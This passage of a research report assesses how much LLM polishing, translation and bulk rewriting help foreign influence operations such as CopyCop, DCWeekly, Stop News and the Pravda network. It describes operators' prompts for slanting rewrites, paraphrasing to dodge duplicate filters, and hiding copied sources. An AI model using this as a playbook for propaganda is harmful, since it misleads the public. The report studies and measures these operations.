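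In this persuasion test, the model wrote all the AI paragraphs from bullet points that gave the writer's position and reasons. This is more than polishing but less than generating text from a topic. Nobody tested how persuasive the improved or rewritten paragraphs were. Those edits changed readers' impressions about half as much as writing from bullet points did, and the gain in persuasion grew with the size of that change, so polishing a finished paragraph would probably add less than 1.41 points.

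AI changed impressions most where the human paragraph was weak. Writers who had seemed unusually unconfident gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained 2.6. The largest gains in persuasion may therefore have come from pairs in which a model replaced a poor paragraph with a decent one, which would help a skilled propagandist less than a beginner.

Röttger and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether AI help can hide a foreign writer. The odds that a reader would take the writer for a native English speaker were about four times higher for AI-assisted paragraphs. The writers were British residents with no reason to pose as anyone else, and the study did not measure how much sounding foreign would have counted against a writer. But the result suggests that AI can improve the disguise of an operator posing as a local even when it barely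 makes the text more persuasive.

LLM help can also weaken a message. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote essays on whether money buys happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on an LLM than among those who had none. The researchers saw similar trends when LLMs edited essays that people had already written. Röttger and colleagues found writers sounding more extreme, and the difference may be because their writers settled on a position before the model wrote anything. An edit that weighs a port's benefits against its costs would work against an operator who wants readers to blame the government for cold hospitals.

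### Fluency and new content

A better result from an edited text can have two causes. The language may be easier to read, or the text may make a stronger case. One can separate them with three versions of the same message, where P is the share of readers who agree after reading:

**fluency gain = P(clean text, same content) − P(raw text, same content)**

**content gain = P(clean text, new content) − P(clean text, same content)**

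In the Varenia example, the raw and proofread posts make the same complaint about the port, so any difference in how persuasive they are is a fluency gain. If the operator then asks for a stronger version, the model might add that the money could have heated every hospital for ten years. The operator never made that claim and may not know whether it is true. Any persuasion it adds comes from generation, even though the operator thinks of the task as polishing.

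Shin and colleagues' experiments held the facts constant, so they measured something close to a fluency gain. They found one, but the readers were judging compensation claims, and the gain was small once the texts were of equal length. Goldstein and colleagues' survey cannot separate the two gains, because GPT-3 wrote new articles, which changed both the language and the content. Röttger and colleagues also measured a combined effect. The rise in how informative the paragraphs seemed was large, more than twice the rise in clarity, so the models may have been adding or spelling out reasons as well as tidying sentences. If so, much of the 1.41 points is a content gain.

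If the model does as it is told, proofreading can make a text more persuasive only by making it more fluent. But according to Röttger and colleagues, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that models changed a text's meaning even when told to correct only the grammar. Investigators who find an operator's request for a "grammar check" therefore cannot assume that the published text makes the same argument as the draft. Comparing the two versions would show any change, and an AI company that keeps the conversation has both.

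### Why a persuasion survey cannot measure reach

A survey shows its texts to everyone who takes part, so a difference between two versions can only be a difference in persuasiveness. Goldstein and colleagues also excluded people who failed attention checks or finished in under three minutes. Such inattentive people may be most of the audience on a social network.

Suppose 2,000 people read the original propaganda and react exactly as the survey participants did. Agreement would rise by 23 percentage points, or 460 people. Replacing the article with GPT-3's best would add 106 people, while showing the flawed original to another 2,000 readers would add 460. Real readers skim and forget, so all these numbers are too high, but the comparison shows why an operator might gain more from spending an hour finding an audience than improving a paragraph.

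Persuasive text could still increase reach indirectly, if people who agree with a post are more likely to share it. Testing this requires data from real platforms. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) collected about 1.57 million pairs of similar tweets from company accounts. Each pair came from one account within 45 days, and one tweet got far more likes than the other. The pairs show that near-identical messages can get very different numbers of likes, but the researchers chose them for that difference, so they can't be used to estimate how much rewording helps on average or how much of the difference was luck.

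Change.org, a petition website, provided a better test. In 2023 it introduced a tool that drafts a petition from a short description, and gave the United States, Britain and Canada full access ten weeks before Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, compared trends in these countries using a collection of 1.5 million petitions. With the tool available, the median petition grew by about 55 words, from 110, and its vocabulary became more varied. Independent raters judged petitions created with access to the tool clearly better written and more persuasive.

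Public response did not improve. The share of petitions that got a comment within 30 days did not change significantly, and the share that reached ten signatures fell by 4.65 percentage points. People who wrote petitions both before and after the tool arrived also did worse with it. The study tests AI generation more than AI polishing, and it cannot distinguish a lack of visitors from a failure to persuade them. The researchers estimate that a little over half of the petitions used the tool when it was available, which would dilute any effect.

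Corpus and colleagues also found that petitions became more alike. Good writing strongly predicted a petition's success before the tool, but afterwards it predicted success only weakly, or even predicted failure. Good prose may once have been a sign that organisers cared enough to write well and gather supporters, and that sign disappears when a tool gives everyone good prose. Polishing a propaganda post likewise doesn't set it apart in a feed full of polished posts.

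## Translation into languages the operators do not write

Translation could add a new audience for a post by making it readable to people who don't know the original language, whereas proofreading and rewriting improve it for people who could already read it. One group of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI linked to Doppelganger, a Russian campaign known for cloning news websites, used the model to translate Russian articles into English and French. The operators had apparently written the articles themselves and needed the model only for translation.

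The operators did not need an LLM to post in languages they do not write, since the baseline already includes free machine translation, and many browsers and social networks translate foreign text for the reader. Suppose the Varenia operator has a Spanish-language page on which a well-written post gets 200 views, a stiff machine translation gets 180 and the untranslated English gets 10. Translation adds up to 190 views, but the LLM adds only 20 of them over machine translation, an uplift of 0.11 (20/180).

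### How LLMs compare with older translators

How much better LLMs translate depends heavily on the language. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an annual translation contest. The organisers chose difficult news articles, social media posts, stories and video transcripts, and collected translations from LLMs, popular online translators and specialist systems. Bilingual annotators, many of them professional translators, marked the errors in each translated passage and scored it from 0 to 100.

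| From English into | Human translator | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | An online translator | NLLB (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 88.7 | 94.2 | 92.5 | 90.6 | 53.5 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 | 78.0 | not scored |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 72.2 | 60.2 | not scored |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 82.8 | 67.2 | 75.6 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 68.0 | 51.8 | 24.1 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 77.0 | 1.7 | not scored |

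The scores are comparable within a row but not between rows, because each language had its own annotators. Gemini beat the online translator by less than four points in Serbian and by about 26 in Icelandic, but Claude 4 scored below the online translator in Icelandic and Estonian.

The last two columns only approximate what operators had before LLMs. The organisers do not name the online translator, and its 2025 version may be much better than its 2022 version. NLLB is a free translator that Meta released months before ChatGPT, but it was probably weaker than the best commercial services of the time. The contest did not test translation out of Russian, which matters most for the operations described below. The best LLMs of late 2026 are newer than any in the table, so LLMs' lead over older translators has probably grown.

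The scores in the Egyptian Arabic row mainly reflect regional variety. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of newspapers, when the organisers had asked for the Egyptian dialect, and this probably explains most of the online translator's score of 1.7. A fake news site would lose little by publishing in standard Arabic, but a comment supposedly from a Cairo taxi driver would sound absurd in it. Serbian, which people write in two alphabets, gave a similar result. When asked for the Latin alphabet, the online translator wrote 98% of its words in Cyrillic, while GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude made no such mistakes. Operators can tell an LLM which variety they want, but most older translators offer only a list of languages.

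LLMs also translate idioms better than earlier systems did, though still unreliably. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) reports substantial improvement since LLMs arrived, but also that many automatic quality measures still score a literal translation of an idiom above a natural one, so human ratings are safer evidence. In *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (2025), Yang, Dou and colleagues checked 900 translations from nine systems and found that the best, GPT-4, got the idiom wrong 28% of the time. Newer models should do better. Literal translation can also expose an operation, as with the "Svetofor coalition" that OpenAI found in a Russian campaign.

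A reader might find no mistakes in GPT-4.1's Serbian and still sense that it was translated from English. One researcher in the WMT25 contest reread 40 documents in Serbian and marked passages that departed from the English wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. Such passages made up about 4% of the human translator's words and about 3.5% of Gemini's, but only around 1% or less for GPT-4.1, Claude and the online translator.

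Tone is harder to assess. In every language except Maasai, the top system scored between 83 and 96 on social media posts, which suggests that informal writing is no longer a serious obstacle. But the annotators were mainly looking for errors, and they may not have counted it as an error when an angry post came out polite. The plans for the next contest, WMT (2026), include tests of formal and informal voice. An operator can ask an LLM for an angry translation, but Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted paragraphs made their writers seem less angry.

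LLMs should also be more consistent, because they can take in a whole article at once and keep a name or term the same throughout. In extra tests at the WMT25 contest, even the best systems still had trouble with specialist terms and, in some language pairs, with grammatical gender. Gender errors matter to an operator with invented characters. In Spanish, "I am tired" is "estoy cansada" if a woman says it and "estoy cansado" if a man does, so a supposed nurse could be a woman in one post and a man in the next, and a spell-checker would not catch the error.

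For the largest languages, free translators already gave operators readable text, and LLMs mostly make it sound more natural and add local colour. LLMs improve quality more in mid-sized languages such as Icelandic and Estonian, but those languages have fewer potential readers.

### Languages with little training data

LLMs may fail altogether in languages with very little written material online. Kocmi and colleagues called the translations into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, largely unusable, and the systems often wrote Swahili instead. The top-scoring system got 9.8, but the human translator got only 9.6 and the annotators rarely agreed with one another, so the scores are weak evidence of which system was best.

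Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, review evidence that LLMs perform much worse in many African languages than in English. They add that a grammatical text may still fail to persuade in a particular political and cultural setting. But the shortage of data behind the performance gap also weakens automated moderation, so a clumsy post in one of these languages could stay online longer than a fluent one in English. In the formula for reach, poorer translation might lower F, the sharing factor, while poorer moderation raises S, the share of views a post gets before removal.

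Operators can avoid the problem by working with local people or by writing in a former colonial language. The cases OpenAI has described fit the second approach. Stop News, discussed below, addressed African audiences in French. The user of "No Bell", a likely Russian account, worked mainly in English and wrote for Facebook pages that OpenAI found posing as news outlets in countries such as Ghana and Kenya.

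Propaganda written in French or English misses many potential readers in Africa, but fewer than it may seem. Schroeder and colleagues cite an estimate that 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, against 74% worldwide. Those online include many of the journalists, politicians and teachers whose posts supply material for radio talk shows. They are also the most likely to read French or English, so an operator may reach them, and radio listeners through them, without using an African language.

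### Better translation on eBay

Measuring how much audience a better translation brings requires a case where translation improved and little else changed. eBay provided one in 2014, when it replaced Bing Translator with its own system for shoppers in Latin America. This is the right comparison for uplift because both systems were machine translators. Three language experts judged translations of the 500 most common searches and accepted 84.4% of Bing's and 91.4% of the new system's. For example, Bing translated "ropa femenina" as "clothes female", while the new system translated it as "women's clothing".

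Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, compared eBay exports from the United States to Spanish-speaking Latin America with its exports to other countries, before and after eBay introduced a new machine translation system. This method removes trends that affected all countries alike. They first estimated that the new system raised exports by at least 17.5%, then put the increase at 10.9% in the version published in 2019. According to MIT News, trade rose by 1.06% for each additional word in an item's title. Inexperienced buyers responded more strongly than experienced ones.

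An 11% increase is large for a moderate improvement in translation, and it shows that awkward machine translation can lose a business a real part of its market. But these shoppers had already come to eBay to buy something. They typed what they wanted in Spanish, the system turned the search into English, and a better translation matched it with more suitable goods. Few people in Spain or Mexico are looking for a story about hospital heating in Varenia, and a smoother translation won't lead them to search for one.

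Propaganda most resembles the eBay case when someone searches for a topic on which their language has few good pages, because a well-translated article might then appear near the top of the results. On a social network, readers don't search, and whether they see a post depends mainly on who published it and how others react. The eBay figure is therefore better read as a high estimate of the gain from replacing one readable translation with another for an existing audience. Brynjolfsson also warned against generalising from it, since eBay had to change little else for the software to help.

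### Trolling Stone and Stop News

In February 2026, OpenAI described an operation it called "Trolling Stone", which defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Some accounts very likely operated from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and others probably from Argentina and Kazakhstan. Most users wrote their instructions in Russian. They generated short articles on general Argentinian news and batches of comments, and they translated Russian articles about the case into Argentinian Spanish. The translated articles went to several kinds of outlet, so the same type of text can be compared across audiences.

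Some of them appeared on Facebook pages that posed as Argentinian news outlets. The six pages were new, registered on 14 and 15 October 2025, and typically had a few hundred followers. Their posts usually drew fewer than ten likes, comments or shares. The operators also took their complaints to a page with a real audience, commenting about Rudnev under Rolling Stone Argentina's posts on music, where one reply read "eh????".

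Regional news outlets in Argentina also published some of the operation's articles, so OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Four on the Breakout Scale. OpenAI could not establish how the articles got there or how many people read them. Fluent Spanish may have helped get them published, since an editor is more likely than a Facebook user to reject a clumsy text. But the operation probably had members in Argentina and Uruguay who could have found a native speaker to correct a machine translation. The LLM may have saved them that work without changing which outlets published the articles.

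Translation also costs little compared with what some operators pay to place articles. Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, reported on internal documents from another Russian operation, "The Company". According to the documents, the operation spent around $280,000 on roughly 250 articles in more than 20 Argentinian outlets, or about $1,100 each. All 15 outlets that the journalists interviewed denied taking money from Russian agents. An operator with that budget could easily have afforded human translators.

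Stop News, which OpenAI first exposed in 2024 and described again in October 2025, appeared to be the work of a Russian marketing company. Its operators typically pasted in a long Russian text and asked ChatGPT to turn it into a video script, then to translate the script into French, and finally to write a description and hashtags to help people find the video. They made the videos with other companies' AI tools, using an artificial newsreader who praised Russia's role in Africa.

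The results differed between platforms:

| Account | Followers | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Main X account | 172 | At most four reposts of any post |
| TikTok channel | About 1,900 | 56 videos, with 87 to 63,300 views each and 105 likes on average |
| YouTube channel | About 1,900 | 50 videos, with 126 to 37,000 views each and about 255,000 in total |

The YouTube videos averaged 5,100 views, and a single video accounted for about a seventh of the total. That is a sizeable audience for such an operation, if the views came from real people. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos elsewhere or that news media had cited them. The views cannot be credited to ChatGPT's French, because the videos also depended on generated pictures, a synthetic voice, and TikTok's and YouTube's recommendations. Older translation software already handled Russian to French adequately, and viewers hear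 the text only once, at the newsreader's speed, so they may not notice flaws in the translation.

One caption contained "ces" (these) where French grammar required "ses" (his, her or its). ChatGPT's translation had the correct word. The two words sound alike, so OpenAI's investigators concluded that software had probably transcribed the caption from the audio and that nobody who knew French had checked it. Only people reading the captions could have seen the mistake. A correct translation can still pick up errors later in production, and operators who don't know the language will not notice them.

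OpenAI lowered its rating of Stop News from Category Three to Category Two because of new findings about its apparent partnerships with websites in Britain, not because the French content had failed. The original rating rested largely on those partnerships, but VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and other researchers later found that they were probably fictional. The operators had used technical flaws to add their material to the sites without the owners' knowledge. Setting the partnerships aside, OpenAI saw activity on several platforms but no significant spread to real communities.

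In April 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) described a Morocco-based YouTube channel that gave a platform to Russian propagandists under EU sanctions. The channel had more than 10.5 million views, about 40 times as many as the Stop News channel. Both offered pro-Russian material in French, so good French alone does not explain the difference.

### The Pravda websites

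The Pravda network, a group of Russian websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages, is the largest test of translation as a way to find readers. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) counted 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions, including French-speaking countries of the Sahel. DFRLab and the Finnish company Check First found more than 3.7 million articles, all taken from Russian news outlets and Telegram channels. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) lists the state news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti among the main sources as of March 2026.

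Not every edition needs much translation. *Pravda Network* (2025), by the Georgian fact-checking project Myth Detector, reports that the Georgian site mainly copies outlets that already publish in Georgian, such as the Kremlin's Sputnik. The copies therefore add readers only if they reach people the original outlets don't.

The clearest readership figures are for the Albanian edition. The Geopost reported an analysis by hybrid.info, which found 2,699 articles on the site between March 2024 and April 2025 and about 11 organic (unpaid) visits a day. At that rate, the site received fewer than two such visits per article. Editions in larger languages may well do better, but if all 140 subdomains drew the same traffic as the Albanian one, the network would get about 1,500 such visits a day.

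The analysis attributed the site's failure to poor and often incomprehensible machine translation, and to its absence from Google's results and from the social networks people use in the region. The Albanian edition is therefore a rare example of the baseline, propaganda badly translated into a smaller language. An LLM would fix the language, and better text might also help the site appear in searches, but it would not create the missing social media accounts. Even if good Albanian made the site ten times as popular, it would have 110 visits a day.

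Myth Detector describes the Pravda network's primary goal as filling search engines and AI models with pro-Kremlin claims, so human visitors may not be its operators' main concern. In April 2026, DFRLab reported finding Pravda content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train LLMs. This does not show how often chatbots repeat the claims. A chatbot that repeats them uses its own words and the user's language, so the quality of Pravda's translation makes no difference to the person reading the answer.

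## Rewriting and paraphrasing existing text in bulk

The Pravda websites translate articles for people who could not read the originals. Other operators use an LLM to reword articles that are already fluent and in their readers' language.

One purpose of rewording text is to hide copying. Anyone can trace a copied article by searching for one of its sentences, but that search won't find a reworded version. Rewording can also change an article's slant. Suppose a Varenian newspaper reports that the port will cost 40 million and that the finance ministry has promised money for hospital heating in the spring. A rewritten version can keep the cost, leave out the promise and call the cold wards a scandal. On social networks, rewording can make one message look like the opinion of many people, because twenty accounts that complain about the port in different words look less coordinated than twenty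 that post the same sentence.

Slanting goes beyond polishing because it adds a message that the source article did not carry. The operator tells the model what opinion to express, and the model writes the text using facts from the newspaper article.

### DCWeekly before and after AI

The most detailed evidence on bulk rewriting comes from DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. Its journalists did not exist, and it helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one about President Zelenskyy buying luxury yachts. The site mixed these stories with thousands of ordinary news articles that its operators had taken from elsewhere.

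Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected almost every post on the site before the exposure became public. They analysed the 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023, about 94 a day. They traced every story published until 20 September to a small group of other websites, mainly The Gateway Pundit, a highly partisan American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The operators had copied these stories word for word, sometimes replacing the source's name with their own.

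From 20 September, searches for snippets of the articles found nothing. The researchers could still match many articles to a source, because the article and source shared facts, people, quotations and pictures and appeared on the same day. One article from the first day included a stray note saying that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News. The researchers used this note and the change in the text to date the adoption of AI.

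After the switch, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand. Wack and colleagues did not use the two months just before the switch as their main comparison, because output had fallen sharply in those months and the comparison would have exaggerated the increase.

Copying and pasting was already quick and free, so AI probably raised output by letting the operators use more sources. Copying had likely limited them to articles that already had the slant they wanted, which only a few sites published. With an LLM, they could take reports from Fox News or Russian state media, translate them where necessary and add the slant themselves. The model left notes in some articles about a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO, and a negative portrayal of Democrats.

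The operators also used AI to choose articles. Some of the leaked notes contain a score for the source story and a short explanation. A Fox News report on alleged abuses at the US tax agency, for example, scored 75. The rise in output therefore reflects the use of AI to select articles as well as rewrite them.

Individual articles also mixed more topics, on average, after the switch. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article concerned each of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of that mix, which is zero when an article keeps to one topic and rises as its content spreads more evenly over several. The average rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it. The researchers concluded that AI had allowed the site to cover a wider range of topics, but an average over articles doesn't directly show this, because a site with one article on each of 28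 topics would score zero.

A second analysis compared articles from June and October 2023, using a classifier that scored each one from 0 to 1 on whether it mentioned a given subject. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, but fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for US domestic news. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October brought more war into the news, but the scores for guns and crime still rose after the researchers accounted for articles about Israel and Ukraine.

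To find out whether the articles had become less convincing, Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 American adults. They randomly chose ten articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine from each period and showed each participant articles from only one period. Participants rated on five-point scales how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Participants found the website equally credible in both periods and were no less willing to share the AI-assisted articles.

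This survey compared the rewritten articles with copied articles that were already fluent, which is the right baseline for an operator who would otherwise copy. The rewritten articles were no more persuasive than the copied ones, and not noticeably less. Because the survey compared different articles from the two periods, rather than the same article before and after rewriting, it measures the effect of everything that changed in the operators' routine, not just the rewording.

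A before-and-after comparison of one website can't show what would have happened without AI. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things may have changed inside the operation at the same time, and the slump in output just before the switch suggests that something did. More staff, more money or a script that collected articles automatically could each have increased output. Comparing the website with a similar one that kept copying articles through the autumn of 2023 would have helped to separate these causes from AI. The researchers also could not tell whether the operators intended the new mix of topics.

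Publishing 2.4 times as many articles brings 2.4 times as many views only if the extra articles attract as many readers each as the old ones did, and Wack and colleagues had no visitor figures. *DC Weekly (dcweekly.org)*, an entry on the news-rating site Media Bias/Fact Check, puts DCWeekly in the category "Minimal Traffic". That is a rough label, but it fits the rest of the evidence. The yacht story, which was invented rather than rewritten from a news report, reached a large audience because people shared it on social media.

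### CopyCop

Soon after DCWeekly was exposed, more fake newspapers appeared, with names such as the Miami Chronicle and The Boston Times. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future calls the network CopyCop and links it to John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in Moscow. Dougan has said he owns the sites but denied that they are part of a Russian influence operation.

CopyCop is closely tied to Storm-1516, the campaign that planted the stories about Zelenskyy's purchases. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) cites VIGINUM's view that CopyCop publishes for several Russian operations and that Storm-1516 is one of the main beneficiaries. Recorded Future now treats the two names as interchangeable.

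The CopyCop network uses LLMs to rewrite press articles. Its sites had uploaded more than 19,000 articles by March 2024, not counting DCWeekly's, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024). Each site seemed to publish automatically every hour. More than 90 articles on one British-themed site, taken from the French-language outlets La Croix and TV5Monde, still contained the operators' instruction to rewrite the text from a conservative position against President Macron's policies. An article in the Miami Chronicle, translated from the Russian newspaper Gazeta, ended with a note that the summary was "in a conservative tone, as requested by the user".

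Rewriting also let the operators use one source several times. On 16 May 2024, The Epoch Times published a report about a senator's warning of terrorism at the US border. Within a day, two CopyCop sites carried it with the same picture but different headlines and text. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) describes this case and reports more than 1,000 invented journalists across 120 new sites.

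The fullest account of the rewriting instructions given to models comes from *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026), which examined 2,646 French articles published between December 2024 and December 2025 on 84 sites that posed as news outlets. On 50 of the sites, at least one article contained traces of the model's instructions or its comments on the task. One article included a complete ten-point checklist, with the model's report on how it had followed each point. The model had to rewrite the source in French, make it different while keeping the essence, remove all mention of other media, condemn Macron and Zelenskyy, and speak well of Putin.

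The checklist combines two of the reasons for rewriting fluent text. Removing the names of other media hides where the article came from, and the political points change what it argues. According to the model's output, it added direct condemnation of both presidents, so the model generated part of the published text even though the task was a rewrite.

The rest of the collection fits these instructions. About 11% of sentences in the average CopyCop article contained a quotation, compared with 32% in articles from a mainstream French press group. The two collections also differ in their authors, sources and aims, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

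Rewriting did not remove all signs of copying. Icard and colleagues found that nearly 10% of the CopyCop articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the mainstream articles. Even when rewriting disguises the original source, an article can still closely resemble those on the operation's other sites.

Few people seem to have read the rewritten articles. When Recorded Future looked in early June 2024, social media users were sharing almost none of the AI-written material, except for that of one new French site. The few articles that spread were ones people had written for a purpose, such as a false report that Zelenskyy had bought Highgrove House, a former home of King Charles. One social media post about it got more than 250,000 views in 24 hours.

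Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) found a similar split on a larger scale. The network had set up over 300 websites in 2025 as of September, including 35 aimed at Americans. Only six of those 35 had carried an original CopyCop story or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 were republishing rewritten news.

According to Recorded Future, the rewritten articles make a fake newspaper look like a working one. The sites sit idle or fill up with news until the operators need one for an invented story, which social media accounts then promote. The rewritten articles can therefore serve their purpose even if hardly anyone reads them, as long as visitors who come for the invented story see a normal-looking front page.

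The best traffic figures would come from the operators, who used Matomo, a program that counts visitors, on their early sites. Recorded Future publicly described the network on 9 May 2024, and the operators registered nearly all of the 120 new domains between 10 and 12 May. They left Matomo off the new sites, probably because it had helped investigators connect the old ones. This meant giving up detailed audience statistics, which suggests that site visits were not their main measure of success. All 84 of the French sites that Icard and colleagues studied have since shut down.

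### One message in many wordings

On social networks, operators can paraphrase a single post into dozens and publish them from different accounts. One reason to do this is the illusory truth effect, documented since the 1970s, in which people tend to judge a statement as more true if they have met it before. The usual explanation is processing fluency, meaning that a familiar claim is easier to take in and so feels truer. A reader who has seen several posts about Varenia's cold wards may find the next one more believable without having learned anything new.

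The effect appears even when people read the same claim in different words, and it usually grows with each repetition. Repetition can also make a view seem more common than it is, which researchers call the illusory consensus effect. But repetition can backfire if readers notice that someone is trying to persuade them. Paraphrasing might therefore keep the benefit of repetition while hiding the campaign behind it.

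In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested AI-paraphrased propaganda on 1,200 American adults. They took messages that many accounts had copied and pasted in two real campaigns. #StopTheSteal claimed that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election, and #Plandemic claimed that powerful people had planned the Covid-19 pandemic. ChatGPT paraphrased each message ten times. The paraphrases used a 44% more varied vocabulary than the originals but stayed close to them in meaning.

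The researchers randomly assigned people to groups. For each campaign, 405 people saw ten posts, seven of which repeated the same message word for word. Another 401 saw ten posts that included seven AI-made variants of the message, and the rest saw control posts. Everyone then answered questions about how true the campaign's claims were, how widely other people accepted them, and whether they would share one of the posts.

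| What participants rated | Identical posts, compared with control | AI variants, compared with control | AI variants, compared with identical posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of the exact claim (six-point scale) | +0.01 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| How widely others accept the broader story | +1.20 | **+1.73** | +0.53 |
| Willingness to share a campaign post | **−0.19** | −0.06 | +0.08 |

Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant. The columns do not subtract exactly, because for two questions the researchers compared each kind of repetition with a different half of the control group.

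Neither kind of repetition significantly raised belief in the exact claim or in the two wider claims the researchers also asked about. The AI variants did make the campaign's story seem more widely accepted, while identical posts did not do so reliably, but a direct comparison of the two groups found no significant difference. The experiment therefore shows that seeing many variants can create an impression of agreement, but not that it does so better than seeing copied and pasted posts.

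The effect on sharing is clearer for identical posts, which made people less willing to share. The AI variants made people neither less nor more willing to share than the control posts did. Compared directly with the identical posts, the variants did slightly better, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.075).

Dash and colleagues expected readers to recognize the attempt to persuade them more easily in identical posts than in AI variants. Some participants did remark that the posts were copied and pasted, but the two groups gave almost the same rating for how strongly the writers were trying to convince them, 5.14 out of 6 for identical posts and 5.20 for the AI variants. Seven posts out of ten on the same subject probably look like a campaign whatever their wording.

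The variants raised Republicans' belief in the exact claim by 0.30 points more than Democrats', and also did more to convince Republicans that others agreed. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, and the result on belief was only just significant (p = 0.046), so it could easily be chance. It is plausible, however, that repetition works best on people who already lean towards a claim, and Republicans in the control group rated the claims at 3.93 out of 6, compared with 2.01 for Democrats.

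The design may have hidden a real effect on belief. The illusory truth effect is strongest when people don't know whether a claim is true, and by 2024 most Americans had firm views on both campaigns. It also shows up best when people judge repeated and new statements side by side, but participants here judged the repeated claims separately. Dash and colleagues consider their results a lower bound because a real campaign can repeat its message over weeks. But a real campaign would rarely fill seven of the ten posts a person sees, so the experiment could also overstate the effect.

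In practice, repetition works only if the same person sees several of the posts. Suppose an operator publishes seven variants and each has a 1% chance of reaching a given user. If the chances are independent, the probability that the user sees two or more is

**1 − 0.99⁷ − 7 × 0.01 × 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.002**

or about one user in 500. If each post instead has a 30% chance of reaching the user, the probability is about 67%. Real chances are not independent, since a person who follows one of the operator's accounts is likely to see others, so the first figure is probably too low. Even so, paraphrasing gives much less repetition to an operator with a small audience than to one with a large audience.

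### Which part of the reach formula changes

Rewriting mainly raises N, the number of items published. DCWeekly's output rose 2.4 times, though AI may not account for all of that. The reach added by the extra items depends on A, the average audience. If a site went from 50 articles a day to 120, the same proportional increase as DCWeekly's, and each article got ten views, the 70 extra articles would add 700 views a day. The site would need almost a year to collect as many extra views as the post about Highgrove House got in 24 hours.

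Rewriting could raise A indirectly if more influencers pass on a site's invented stories when the site is full of other articles. Measuring this would require publishing the same story on a full site and on a nearly empty one, which none of these studies did. The gain from AI is probably small, because copied articles can also fill a site. DCWeekly already looked like a busy newspaper before September 2023, and an LLM only made its copying harder to notice.

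Paraphrasing could raise S, the share of views before removal, if a platform restricts identical posts. X, for example, once announced that it would suppress low-quality posts with "similar or duplicate content". Dash and colleagues expect paraphrases to get past such filters, but did not test any platform's filter.

Some campaigns have reached large audiences without careful paraphrasing. DFRLab examined 45 Storm-1516 campaigns against Armenia and found a group of six accounts that posted near-identical messages in eight to twelve campaigns each. In a sample of 15 of the campaigns, 475 posts drew 149.5 million views on X, a total that includes every post and not only the near-identical ones.

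Based on the experiment, AI rewriting might increase F, the sharing factor, but only slightly. People who saw identical posts lost interest in sharing, while people who saw the AI variants did not. The gain applies only to readers who have already seen the message several times, because someone who sees a single post can't tell whether other accounts have used the same words.

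## Placing AI-edited articles in real news outlets

CopyCop's rewritten articles had few readers because they ran on sites with small audiences. An operator can avoid that problem by getting an article into an outlet that already has an audience, but then an editor has to accept it.

Fluent language may well matter most when the reader is an editor. Readers may trust a clumsy post a little less and share it less often, but an editor who rejects a clumsy article keeps it from the outlet's whole audience. Editors also have many submissions to choose from and fewer copy editors to fix them, so they have good reason to prefer an article that needs no work. Employers made a similar choice when they hired 8% more jobseekers when software had tidied their CVs.

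For submitted articles, the formula for reach needs one more term:

**expected readers = M × p × A**

M is the number of submissions, p is the share that editors accept, and A is the average readership of an accepted article. Suppose the Varenia operator poses as a local economist and offers a column about the port to 20 newspapers, where an accepted column would average 5,000 readers. If editors accept 1% of columns in unedited English, 10% of those from a free translator and 15% of those from an LLM, the operator can expect 1,000, 10,000 and 15,000 readers. The LLM's uplift over the translator is 0.5. These percentages are invented, and the real ones are the main information missing from the cases below.

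### Bogus Bylines

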